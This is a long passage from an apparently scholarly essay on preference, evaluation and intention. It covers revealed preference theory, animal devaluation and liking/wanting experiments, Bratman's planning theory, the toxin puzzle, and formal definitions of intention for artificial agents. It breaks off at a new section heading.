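The argument for totality starts from an assumption economists make whenever they predict a choice, that people choose the alternative they most prefer among those they know to be available. If Jill's preferences left out her moral commitments, and those commitments sometimes changed what she did, her preferences would not determine her choices and the assumption would be false. Hausman also denies that preferring something means thinking it better for oneself. Abigail can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while rightly convinced that the result won't affect her interests.

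On this account, Sen's committed donor prefers to give, and her commitment helps put giving at the top of her ranking. Sen would say she chose against her preference. The disagreement is partly about the word "preference", but Hausman's usage has a drawback. If the squash player swings his racquet, the assumption about choice implies that at that moment he preferred hitting his opponent. Watson would say he acted against his own evaluation. Hausman can accept both descriptions, because he calls a preference an evaluation only in the sense that it is a ranking that influences choice, whatever its source. His "preference" is therefore closer to Watson's motivational system than to the valuational one.

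Nobody has the complete and perfectly ordered preferences that economic theory describes. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one, for example, depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is dieting, and whether the second scoop might drip on his suit. To rank alternatives in a way that held in every situation, he would have to rank whole states of the world. Hausman regards complete preferences as an idealization that works tolerably well when there are few alternatives and the context hardly varies, as when someone is choosing between a handful of cars.

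### Whether preference is anything more than choice

Many economists prefer to study choice without referring to mental states. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of demand on observable choices alone, a project that became known as revealed preference theory. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) separates this research programme from two claims that often accompany it. The first is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The second, stronger claim is that preferences are just patterns of choice, so that "she prefers X to Y" means only that she would choose X in certain circumstances where Y is available.

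Critics of the bolder claim object that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. In an example that Beck retells, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado. Critics also object that if preferring the falafel is the same as choosing it, the preference can't explain the choice. Hausman adds that in a game where I move first and you move second, I have to plan around outcomes that only you can choose between. Since I never choose between them, the behavioural view implies that I have no preferences among them and so no basis for a plan.

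Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) concedes that beliefs matter, but only for describing the options. The economist has to describe them as the agent sees them, so Sam's choice is described as choosing something he believed was avocado. Under this "limited mentalism", preference is still a pattern of choice among the options.

The behavioural view is attractive mainly because it makes no assumptions about what causes choices. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that people choose from habit, impulse, obligation and careful calculation, and that economists have applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. A theory of consistent choice covers all these cases. Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory are unlikely to be mental states. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the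 taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To represent her choices as consistent, the theorist has to say that she prefers coffee on mornings without a meeting, even though she may not have thought about meetings on Monday. Thoma sees such fine-grained preferences as a summary of behaviour that helps us infer the desires behind it, in this case for the taste of coffee and for calm.

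In reply to the complaint about explanation, Vredenburgh (2020) argues in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that a theory can explain choices by bringing many of them under one pattern, without naming their causes.

Thoma seems right that no such ranking need exist in the woman's head. Hausman doesn't think this helps the behavioural view, because her actual choices, coffee one day and tea the next, are no more fine-grained than her desires. He also argues that saying someone would choose toast over bran flakes, when she has never faced the choice, credits her now with a disposition to take the toast if she came to believe that both were on offer. He calls such a disposition a mental preference. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) compares preferences to electrons, which physicists treat as real although nobody observes them directly. Beck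 argues that one can treat the mind as a black box without being a behaviourist. A functionalist identifies a preference by its causal role, so quite different mechanisms can realize the same preference. Hausman has accepted a related point from Francesco Guala, that animals, committees and robots might have preferences in the sense of dispositions that depend on belief, and now restricts his own mentalist account to humans.

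A record of past choices is also little help in predicting what a chooser will do when an outcome loses its value. Experimenters can cause this loss of value deliberately.

### Spoiling the outcome

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) did so in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*. The procedure had three steps.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, either sugar or a mixed grain diet. They also received the other kind for free, whether or not they pressed.
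2. With no lever to press, some rats ate the pellet they had worked for and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Others became ill after eating the free pellet. Both groups had therefore been ill and had learned to avoid a food.
3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The rats that had learned to avoid the food they used to earn pressed less than the others.

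The third step matters most. If spoiled pellets had still arrived, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without them, it had to combine two things it had learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control*, modelled the difference between combining knowledge in this way and relying on a stored value. In a simplified form, an agent that looks ahead computes

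V(press) = P(food | press) · *u*(food)

while an agent that relies on habit keeps a running score and corrects it after each press by a fraction α of its error, where *r* is the reward just received:

Q(press) ← Q(press) + α(*r* − Q(press))

Suppose the food is worth 1 and every press has produced it, so that V and Q are both about 1 after training. Illness then cuts *u*(food) to 0. V drops to 0 immediately, but Q stays at about 1 until the rat presses again and finds the food worthless. Like the habit, the 142-line table that could play the key-and-door grid would keep sending the agent to a goal that had become worthless.

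After long training, rats can keep pressing a lever for food they now evaluate as bad. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500, then paired the food pellets with illness. This reduced pressing in the rats given 100 but had no detectable effect in those given 500, even though they had learned to reject the pellets.

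In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994), Dickinson and Bernard Balleine drew two criteria from such experiments. Behaviour is goal-directed if it depends on knowledge of the causal relation between the action and its outcome, and on the outcome's current value as a goal. Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes had earlier called these the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

Devaluation tests for desire. To test for belief, an experimenter can leave the food's value unchanged and break the connection between the food and the action. Lynn Hammond (1980) trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water, then began to deliver water just as often when they did not press. Water still followed some presses, but pressing no longer made it more likely, and the rats largely stopped. Wayne Hershberger (1986) showed that an animal can look goal-directed and still fail this test. He placed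 chicks in front of a food bowl that retreated twice as fast as they approached it and came towards them when they ran away. The chicks kept running towards the bowl, though they would have run away from it if they had understood the arrangement.

These results support the claim that the value of the food and the rat's knowledge of the lever can be changed separately, much as Sternberg's criterion requires. Illness changes the food's value without changing what the rat knows about the lever, while free water does the reverse. The results do not separate evaluation from preference, because making the food worse also lowers it in any ranking.

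Habit and foresight also seem to depend on different parts of the rat's brain. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau (2003) found that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex ignored devaluation even after short training, while rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex stayed sensitive to it even after long training.

The effect of overtraining has held up less well. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1985) found that rats trained on two actions with two different outcomes remained sensitive to devaluation after extended practice, so the effect may depend on the rat having only one action to perform. In humans, Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty (2009) found that people who had practised for three days kept working for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people who had practised for one day slowed down. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits: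 Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction*, by Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018), reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people through longer training. Failing a devaluation test is also weak evidence of habit, because the agent may not have connected the change in value with its present situation, or may have cared too little about the change for the experimenter to detect a difference.

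### When a need changes before the value does

Balleine (1992) found that whether a hungrier animal works harder for a food depends on its past experience of eating that food. In *Instrumental Performance Following a Shift in Primary Motivation Depends on Incentive Learning*, he trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a new food, then made them hungry and tested them with no food delivered. They pressed no more than rats that were still well fed, unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Similarly, rats trained while hungry kept pressing at their old rate when full, unless they had previously eaten the food when full. Dickinson and Balleine call this learning from past experience *incentive learning*.

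So the rat stores a value for a food and revises it when it eats the food in the new state, rather than reading the value directly from its bodily needs. The same can be true of an aversion. In experiments Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991, rats became ill once after eating a food but went on pressing for it until they had tasted it again. Balleine, Dickinson and a colleague later gave rats an anti-nausea drug during this second tasting, and the drop in pressing was smaller. The rats apparently learned that the food was bad by feeling sick when they tasted it again.

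Rescorla disputed how general this is, reporting in 1992 that a single pairing of food and illness could reduce responding without a second tasting. The interpretation is also open. A rat that has never eaten sugar while hungry doesn't know how good sugar is when one is hungry. One could call this a gap in its understanding instead of its evaluation, and the experiment doesn't settle which description is better. Either way, the result counts against treating "desire" as a single quantity that rises with need. Even in rats, hunger is separate from the value placed on a food, whereas Watson supposed that, as we normally think, animals have appetites and no values. However, nobody has shown that a rat judges anything to be worthwhile.

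### Liking and wanting

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson instead divide desire into "liking", the pleasure of a reward, and "wanting", the pull of the reward and its cues. They use quotation marks because the reactions they measure need not be conscious. To measure "liking", they drip a solution into a rat's mouth and film its face. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter quinine, and human infants react similarly.

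Researchers had long suspected that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward*, used a toxin to destroy up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. Such rats will starve beside food unless someone feeds them. But they licked their lips at the taste of sugar, a sign of liking, as much as normal rats did. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste that came before illness, and a tranquillizer that makes food taste better to normal rats increased their liking reactions too.

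The opposite change, raising dopamine, gave a matching result. In *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards*, Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mice with about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. These mice ate and drank more than normal mice. On a runway with a sweet reward at the far end, they left the start box sooner, paused less and went more directly to the reward, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no greater liking.

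Something similar can happen in people. In *The Reinforcing and Subjective Effects of Morphine in Post-Addicts*, Richard Lamb and colleagues (1991) let five former heroin users press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes to earn an injection. The participants worked for a 3.75-milligram dose of morphine but didn't keep working for a placebo, even though the effects they reported from the two were indistinguishable. Robinson and Berridge similarly explain addiction as wanting that grows while liking stays level or shrinks. The study shows that such a split can occur, but with only five participants it provides little evidence of how common it is.

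"Wanting" in this sense also follows different rules from the goal values in Balleine's experiments. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that a lever's appearance signalled a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. The rats learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to give them an acute need for salt, which they had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the salt again. A new need can therefore immediately change how attractive a cue is, whereas the value of a goal may not change until the animal tastes it again.

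Changes in dopamine alter wanting without altering liking, but a manipulation that alters only liking is harder to find. Peciña and Berridge (2005) increased liking in rats by injecting an opioid into a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, but the rats also ate more. The tranquillizer given to the dopamine-depleted rats comes closest, but those rats may have been too impaired to show any change in wanting.

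It is also unclear what the faces measure. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren showed in 1978 that rats still produce many of the same reactions after surgery disconnects the forebrain from the brainstem, so the reactions may be partly reflexes. Dopamine may also matter more to human pleasures than to a rat's enjoyment of sugar. In *Dopamine Modulates the Reward Experiences Elicited by Music* (2019), Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it, and a placebo in separate sessions. The participants enjoyed music more on the first drug and less on the second.

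### Stages of choice

Antonio Rangel, Colin Camerer and Read Montague (2008) combine many such findings in *A Framework for Studying the Neurobiology of Value-Based Decision Making*, which divides a choice into five processes. These match understanding, evaluation, preference and action only loosely.

| Process | What happens | Nearest part |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The brain registers the body's state, the surroundings and the possible actions | Understanding |
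| Valuation | Each action gets a value | Evaluation, already combined with beliefs about results |
| Action selection | The brain compares the values and settles on an action | Preference and action |
| Outcome evaluation | The brain registers how good the result was | Evaluation |
| Learning | Feedback changes the other processes for next time | None |

Valuation here covers more than evaluation does in the four-part division. A rat that values pressing the lever has already combined how much the food is worth to it with the chance that pressing will produce the food. Rangel and colleagues also describe three systems that each assign values: a goal-directed one, a habitual one, and a "Pavlovian" one that drives built-in responses such as approaching food. These systems can assign different values to the same action, as in the overtrained rat and perhaps Watson's kleptomaniac.

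Experiments on monkeys provide some evidence that evaluation comes before preference. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2008) offered monkeys pairs of juices drawn from a set of three, and recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Some neurons fired according to the value of one particular juice, regardless of which other juice was on offer, as one would expect if the brain values each option separately before comparing them. Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causally Related to Economic Choices*, stimulated the region with a weak current while a monkey considered an offer, and shifted its choices in the direction they had predicted from the neurons' activity.

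Rangel and colleagues left open whether valuation has to finish before action selection begins. Paul Cisek and John Kalaska (2005) recorded neurons that plan arm movements in monkeys that had two possible targets and did not yet know which to reach for. The neurons prepared both reaches at once, and preparation for the wrong one faded when the monkey learned which target was right. Cisek has argued that possible actions compete while evidence for and against them is still coming in, and that the brain has no separate stage for settling their values.

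In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the neural evidence for such values fits other explanations at least as well, and that a brain could learn which option to take without computing a value for any of them. A monkey might compare two juices directly and still choose so consistently that an observer could assign each juice a utility. Similarly, finding utilities that fit a language model's choices well does not show that the model computed a value for each option before it chose.

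## The view that intention is a further part

A woman who hears on Monday about a concert on Saturday may want to go, think it worth the money and prefer it to an evening at home, without having decided to go. Once she decides, she looks up the buses, tells a friend where to meet her and turns down a dinner invitation. On the view the philosopher Michael Bratman sets out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), her decision has put her in a new state, an intention, which is neither a belief nor a desire nor a combination of the two.

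### Settling what to do

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from the fact that people plan. They decide things in advance to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves, and an intention is typically one element in such a plan. When the woman decides to go to the concert, she settles whether she will go. Desire alone doesn't settle this, because she could want to go more than she wanted anything else and still be deliberating.

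An intention also resists reconsideration. She won't weigh up the concert again every time she passes a cinema, although she will if she falls ill. On Monday her plan is only partial, so she still has to work out details such as how to get home afterwards. The plan also rules out options that don't fit, such as dinner across town at eight. Desires don't rule out options in this way. A man can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, even if he knows he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to *intend* to do both. He would violate what Bratman calls strong consistency, which requires that an agent could carry out all her intentions together if her beliefs were true.

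This is weaker than requiring her to believe that she will succeed. In one of Bratman's examples, a cyclist intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home but knows that he tends to ride on without thinking. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't.

Choices between equally good options seem to show that intention is something beyond evaluation and preference. If two concerts on Saturday appeal to the woman equally, her evaluations and preferences are tied, yet she can pick one and then plan around it. But acting often breaks the tie by itself. An agent might be in a corridor with a key three steps away on each side. If it happens to step left, the left key is two steps away and the right key is four, so an agent that recalculates the best move at every step will keep going left without any commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports a similar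 proposal by Eugene Chislenko, that one can drift until an option stands out. It replies that drifting won't help when two options are too different to rank, because a small improvement in one doesn't make it better than the other. For example, someone torn between two careers may remain torn after one employer adds fifty pounds to the salary.

The friend also needs to know which hall to go to before the woman has taken a first step that would make one concert better than the other. A Humean can answer that telling the friend is the first step, since the woman names a hall at random and then has a reason to go there. Bratman's extra state is then left to explain only the interval in which she has decided but not yet acted.

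Bratman also has to explain why anyone should stick to a plan. If having decided to do something were a further reason to do it, a foolish decision could help justify itself. According to the encyclopedia, Bratman denied that it was a further reason, and argued in 1987 that people with stable and consistent plans get more of what they want in the long run. But sticking to a plan will sometimes make things worse. If the long-run benefit is a reason to stick to the plan even then, a foolish decision can help justify itself after all. If it isn't, Bratman is recommending a habit that sometimes makes people act irrationally. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, among others, conclude that intentions are subject to no special requirements and that there are only reasons for and against acts.

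### Two targets

Bratman uses a video game example to try to refute what he calls the Simple View, which holds that people intend to do whatever they do intentionally. A player guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target intentionally, in just the way he was trying to.

Now the player plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. He still hit target 1 intentionally. If that means he intended to hit it, he must have intended to hit target 2 as well, since he tried equally hard to hit both.

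In the third version the games are linked, and the player knows that the machines shut down if both missiles are about to hit. It can still be sensible to play both. Suppose each missile has a 0.3 chance of being on course, independently of the other, and that they arrive together. The player's chance of winning is 0.3 if he plays one game and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if he plays both, since he then wins when exactly one missile is on course. Playing both is better whenever his chance *p* of hitting each target is below a half, because 2*p*(1 − *p*) is then greater than *p*.

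If the player hits target 1, then according to the Simple View he intended to hit it, and by symmetry he also intended to hit target 2. But he knows that he can't hit both, so his intentions would be inconsistent with his beliefs and he would be irrational. The player plainly wasn't irrational, so Bratman rejects the Simple View. The player intended only to *try* for each target.

A defender of the Simple View might say that the player intentionally hit only "one of the targets". Bratman replies that the player steered one missile by watching target 1 and the other by watching target 2, which is different from firing one shot at a pair of targets. Hugh McCann's answer, summarized in the encyclopedia, is better. If consistency is a presumption that good reasons can override, the player can rationally intend to hit both targets. Bratman needs a second state, something like a guiding desire,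 to explain what steers each missile, but McCann thinks that state is unnecessary. The case shows that the Simple View and strict consistency can't both be right, but it doesn't settle which to give up.

### Choice with commitment

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned Bratman's ideas into logic by stating exactly when an agent may drop a goal. They describe the agent's beliefs by the set of courses of events that it considers possible. From these it chooses some, and its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen ones. An agent *x* has a *persistent goal* that *p* if it has the goal that *p* will come true, believes that *p* is not true yet, and will not drop the goal before it believes either that *p* has come true or that it never will:

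P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) ≡ GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*))

BEL stands for belief, □¬*p* means that *p* is false from now on, and BEFORE(*a*, *b*) means that *b* does not happen until *a* has happened. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having done it, and of having believed just beforehand that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes doing the action by accident.

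This agent is fanatical, because it can keep pursuing a goal that no longer serves a purpose. Suppose it has the persistent goal of getting the key in the small grid, and someone then unlocks the door. The agent does not have the key yet and can still reach it, so it keeps trying to get the key even though it no longer needs it. Cohen and Levesque therefore add a version in which the agent may also drop the goal when it stops believing some further proposition *q*, here that the door is locked. But *q* has to cover every circumstance in which giving up would be sensible, and the logic has no utilities from which the agent could work these out.

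*Intention is commitment with expectation* distinguishes logics of agency that treat intention as basic from those that construct it from simpler parts. Cohen and Levesque construct it from an agent's beliefs, its choices and a rule about when those choices may change, so an intention is a pattern in how choices persist and not a further kind of state. Their theory also influenced software built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

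### Doing without the further part

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), began with intentional action and did not treat intention as a separate mental state. On her account, an action is intentional if a certain question "Why?" applies to it, one that asks for the agent's reason. Her example is a man who moves a handle up and down to pump water, and pumps the water to fill the cistern of a house. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of the same action, and he acts intentionally under each description. But if someone asks why he is clicking out a rhythm with the pump, and he hadn't noticed that he was, the question doesn't apply. If he answers "For no particular reason", the question does apply, but he has no reason to give.

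Anscombe also thought that the man knows what he is doing without observation. He doesn't have to watch his arms to know that he is pumping, just as people normally don't have to look to know whether their legs are crossed. Davidson's counterexample, which Bratman retells, is a man who presses hard on a typewriter to make ten carbon copies but doubts that the tenth is coming through. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it.

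Followers of Anscombe extend her account to intentions about the future. Someone who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday is already on the way to doing so, even if her progress is too slight to notice. This explains why people say "I'm visiting the zoo on Thursday". The account is harder to apply to the encyclopedia's example of a man who means to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. He can't be on the way to doing that, because it has become impossible. It seems more natural to say that he has one route in mind and is walking another.

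Davidson changed his mind about intention because people can intend things they have done nothing about, such as reviewing a book they haven't opened. In 1978 he proposed that an intention is a kind of evaluation, an *all-out* judgement that an action is desirable. A desire for cake involves only the judgement that eating it is desirable in so far as it is sweet, whereas someone who intends to eat it has judged eating it desirable without qualification.

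Equally good options are a problem for the view that an intention is an all-out judgement. If the judgement is that one act is *better* than its rivals, nobody could decide between two equally good concerts. If it is only that the act is no worse, someone could intend to go to both. Weakness of will is another problem. A smoker concludes that he ought to quit but decides to carry on. Davidson replied that the smoker's conclusion was relative to the considerations he had in view, so it didn't contradict his all-out judgement in favour of smoking. According to the encyclopedia, few philosophers are convinced. It seems possible to think smoking is the worse option, without qualification, and light up anyway.

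Sinhababu, who defends the strong Humean theory of action, holds that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs, with no further state or special judgement. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) uses these pairs to try to explain the facts that critics say such accounts leave out. Some of these facts look manageable. A desire to hear the concert, with a belief about the buses, is enough to send the woman to the timetable, and once she has bought a ticket she has more to lose by changing her mind. Consistency is harder to explain. The man who wants to play basketball and wants to finish his paper has a suitable belief to go with each desire, so if every such pair were an intention, he would intend both. A Humean has to say which pairs count, perhaps only the pair that will prevail over the other, and then explain why it was irrational for him to intend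 both when it wasn't irrational to want both.

### The toxin puzzle

A puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983 poses a difficulty for all these accounts. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if it finds it, the money will be in your account in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

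If the million is worth 1,000 and the day of illness −1, then intending to drink the toxin and drinking it is worth 999, intending to drink it and then not drinking it is worth 1,000, and not intending to drink it is worth 0. By tomorrow afternoon the scanner has already checked your intention, so drinking can only lower your total by 1. You can foresee this tonight, which seems to make the intention impossible to form, although you have an excellent reason to form it. Kavka concluded that reasons for intending something have to be reasons for doing it.

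The reductive theories predict this easily. On Davidson's account, you would have to judge that drinking the toxin is desirable, and the million doesn't make it desirable. On Sinhababu's, you would have to believe that drinking it will help you get something you want, and you know that it won't. Anscombe's question gives the same result, because "for the money" would be a false answer to "Why are you going to drink it?"

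Bratman has more to explain, because if intention is a separate state that people can adopt by simply picking one of two equal options, it isn't obvious why they can't adopt the intention to drink the toxin. He can answer that people form intentions by considering what to do when the time comes, and that the money is irrelevant to whether to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. David Gauthier argued, however, that a rational person can adopt the plan, win the money and drink the toxin, because the full plan is worth 999 and someone who foresees backing out gets 0.

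In Cohen and Levesque's account, whether an agent can have the goal of drinking the toxin when midnight comes depends on the escape clause. An agent's goals have to hold in courses of events that it considers possible. If it foresees dropping the goal once the money arrives, it believes that it won't drink, so it can't have the goal at midnight. But the definition doesn't restrict how a persistent goal comes about. A programmer could write an unconditional one into a machine just before midnight, and the machine would win the million and then drink the toxin.

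### What the pilots intend

Two pilots are about to bomb the same munitions factory, which stands next to a school. Both know that the bombs will kill the children. One, the terror bomber, wants to kill them to break the enemy's morale. The other, the strategic bomber, wants to destroy the factory and regrets the deaths. They have the same beliefs about the results and make the same movements, but philosophers usually say that only the terror bomber *intends* to kill the children, while the strategic bomber merely foresees their deaths.

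In his 1987 book, Bratman explains the difference between the two bombers by how an intention affects planning. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so if they move to another school, he changes course. He also can't order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate them, because that would wreck his plan. The strategic bomber doesn't have to work out how to kill them, and he can order the troop movement and be relieved that they would be evacuated.

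Cohen and Levesque's definition can fail to distinguish this pair. Suppose the strategic bomber never doubts that destroying the factory will kill the children. Every course of events he chooses then contains their deaths, so their deaths are one of his goals. He believes they are still alive. If the raid succeeds, he doesn't drop the goal before he believes them dead. He therefore meets all three conditions, and their deaths count as his persistent goal. The definition gives the right answer only if at some point he believes the children might survive, and drops the goal of their deaths while keeping the goal of destroying the factory.

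The distinction matters in ethics because of the *doctrine of double effect*, which permits some harms as side effects that it forbids as ends or means. But as Jonathan Bennett pointed out, the terror bomber can say in his defence that he only needs the enemy to *believe*, until the war is over, that the children are dead. If the children then came back to life, his plan would have worked just as well. Almost nobody thinks this shows that he didn't intend to kill them, but it is hard to say how close two outcomes have to be for intending one to count as intending the other.

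A person can also do something intentionally without intending it. Suppose Anscombe's man learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping because someone is paying him to. According to the encyclopedia, he poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires to poison them.

### Definitions for artificial agents

Several computer scientists have defined intention so that it could be calculated for a machine. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. The agent has probabilities, utilities and a choice of actions. They propose that an agent aims at an outcome if it would not have acted had its action been unable to affect that outcome.

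In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and going to jail is worth −200. If the chance of jail is one in ten, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80 and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rufus's death is fixed, so that he dies whatever Louis does, doing nothing is worth 100 and Louis stays at home. If Sibella's death is fixed instead, the values remain 80 and 0, and he still plants the bomb. Louis therefore intended to affect whether Rufus died, but not whether Sibella did.

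If each death is worth 50 to him, fixing either one alone leaves doing nothing at 50 against 80, so he still plants the bomb. Only fixing both makes doing nothing the better option. The definition therefore looks for the smallest *set* of outcomes **O** that takes away his reason to act:

E[*u*(*a*)] ≤ E[*u*(*a*′), with **O** fixed as *a* would have left it]

Here *a* is what he did and *a*′ is the best action in a *reference set* of alternatives. He intended to affect every member of the smallest such set of variables. A second step defines the outcome he intended to bring about as the best one he thought possible, so a surgeon whose patient dies did not intend the death.

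The result depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. Suppose a philanthropist, Daniel, can fund five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics, or nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 and running a programme costs 1, so he chooses the first programme, which has a net value of 8. If the reference set includes the second programme, he intended only the schools, because fixing the five schools raises that programme's value to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 and he would switch to it, while fixing the four clinics raises no alternative above 5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intended both the schools and the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the answer that he intended both. They suggest comparing an action with the default or with what society expects, but accept that people may disagree about which reference set is right.

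What an agent counts as intending also depends on which variables the model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If it has a variable only for his death, she counts as intending to kill him. Bennett's problem arises again here, and the modeller settles it by choosing the variables.

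Their treatment of intentional action is also weak. They count an action as intended if the agent had at least one alternative and none was better. By this definition, Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens from nerves, would have let go intentionally, because letting go served his desires. They avoid this by supposing that he had no alternative at that moment. That may well be true, but an observer would need the definition to find that out.

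Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a different fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. A recommender system might get a reward when a user watches, and its highest reward when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. The system can't make anyone fall asleep, but because that is the best possible outcome, the definition implies that it intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user has fallen asleep.

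Ward and colleagues also fix outcomes, but only in the circumstances where the agent was aiming at them. In their definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other policy would have been at least as good for it as the one it followed, had the outcome been guaranteed anyway, and if no smaller set of guarantees would have been enough. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its decision affects.

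In the small grid with the key and the door, for example, reaching the goal adds 20 points and each move subtracts 1. The agent may stop at any time, and picking up the key also switches on a lamp that affects nothing. Fetching the key and going to the goal takes ten moves, so it scores 10. The alternatives to compare are stopping at once and heading straight for the door.

| What is guaranteed | Stop at once | Straight for the door | Intended? |
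|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −2, because the door is locked | |
| The agent has the key | 0 | 20 − 6 = 14 | Yes, 14 beats 10 |
| The lamp is on | 0 | −2 | No, fetching the key is still best |
| The agent gets the 20 for the goal | 20 | 18 | Yes, 20 beats 10 |

So the agent intends the end and the means, but not the side effect. The same test distinguishes the terror bomber from the strategic bomber. If the children were going to die of a disease anyway, only the strategic bomber would still need to fly.

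The definition fails when two options are equally good. There are two equally short routes from the key to the door. If the agent takes one and the other is in the reference set, the other route is already as good without guaranteeing any outcome. The smallest set of guarantees is therefore empty, which implies that the agent intended nothing. Bratman's argument began with this kind of choice. The definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner has the same gap, and in both cases someone has to exclude equally good alternatives from the reference set by hand.

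Both definitions can also fail to count an outcome as intended even though the agent values it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies for good grades, which will also get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each add 10. She would study for the job alone. If the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades, but if the grades were guaranteed, she would get both without studying. The smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would stop her studying therefore contains only the grades, and according to the definition she didn't intend to get the job. Adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment corrects the result, but only by fitting the model to the answer.

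Because nobody can directly observe a machine's beliefs and utilities, Ward and colleagues add a version based on behaviour, in which experimenters guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally under every such change and switches policies only for a strictly better result. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of one agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin wasn't enough to explain why it went there. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end when the coin was put in front of it, so by this test it had intended to get the coin.

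However, the guarantee can change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have learned from the extra sentence what the text was about, or may have given more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful. In trying to fix the outcome, the experimenter may also have changed the agent's understanding or its evaluation.

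Intention may also need to be treated as a matter of degree when an agent acts under uncertainty. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes numerical measures of an agent's agency and of how intentional its behaviour appears, for use after an autonomous system has caused harm.

None of these tests detects a plan in Bratman's sense, and Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention *with which* an agent acts from an intention for the future. When the 142-line table for the key-and-door grid starts with the key already collected, it goes straight to the door. If we judge the table by its moves, as the CoinRun agents were judged, it intended to get the key, even though it looks up each move separately and has never settled on a plan.

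## Agents built from separate parts

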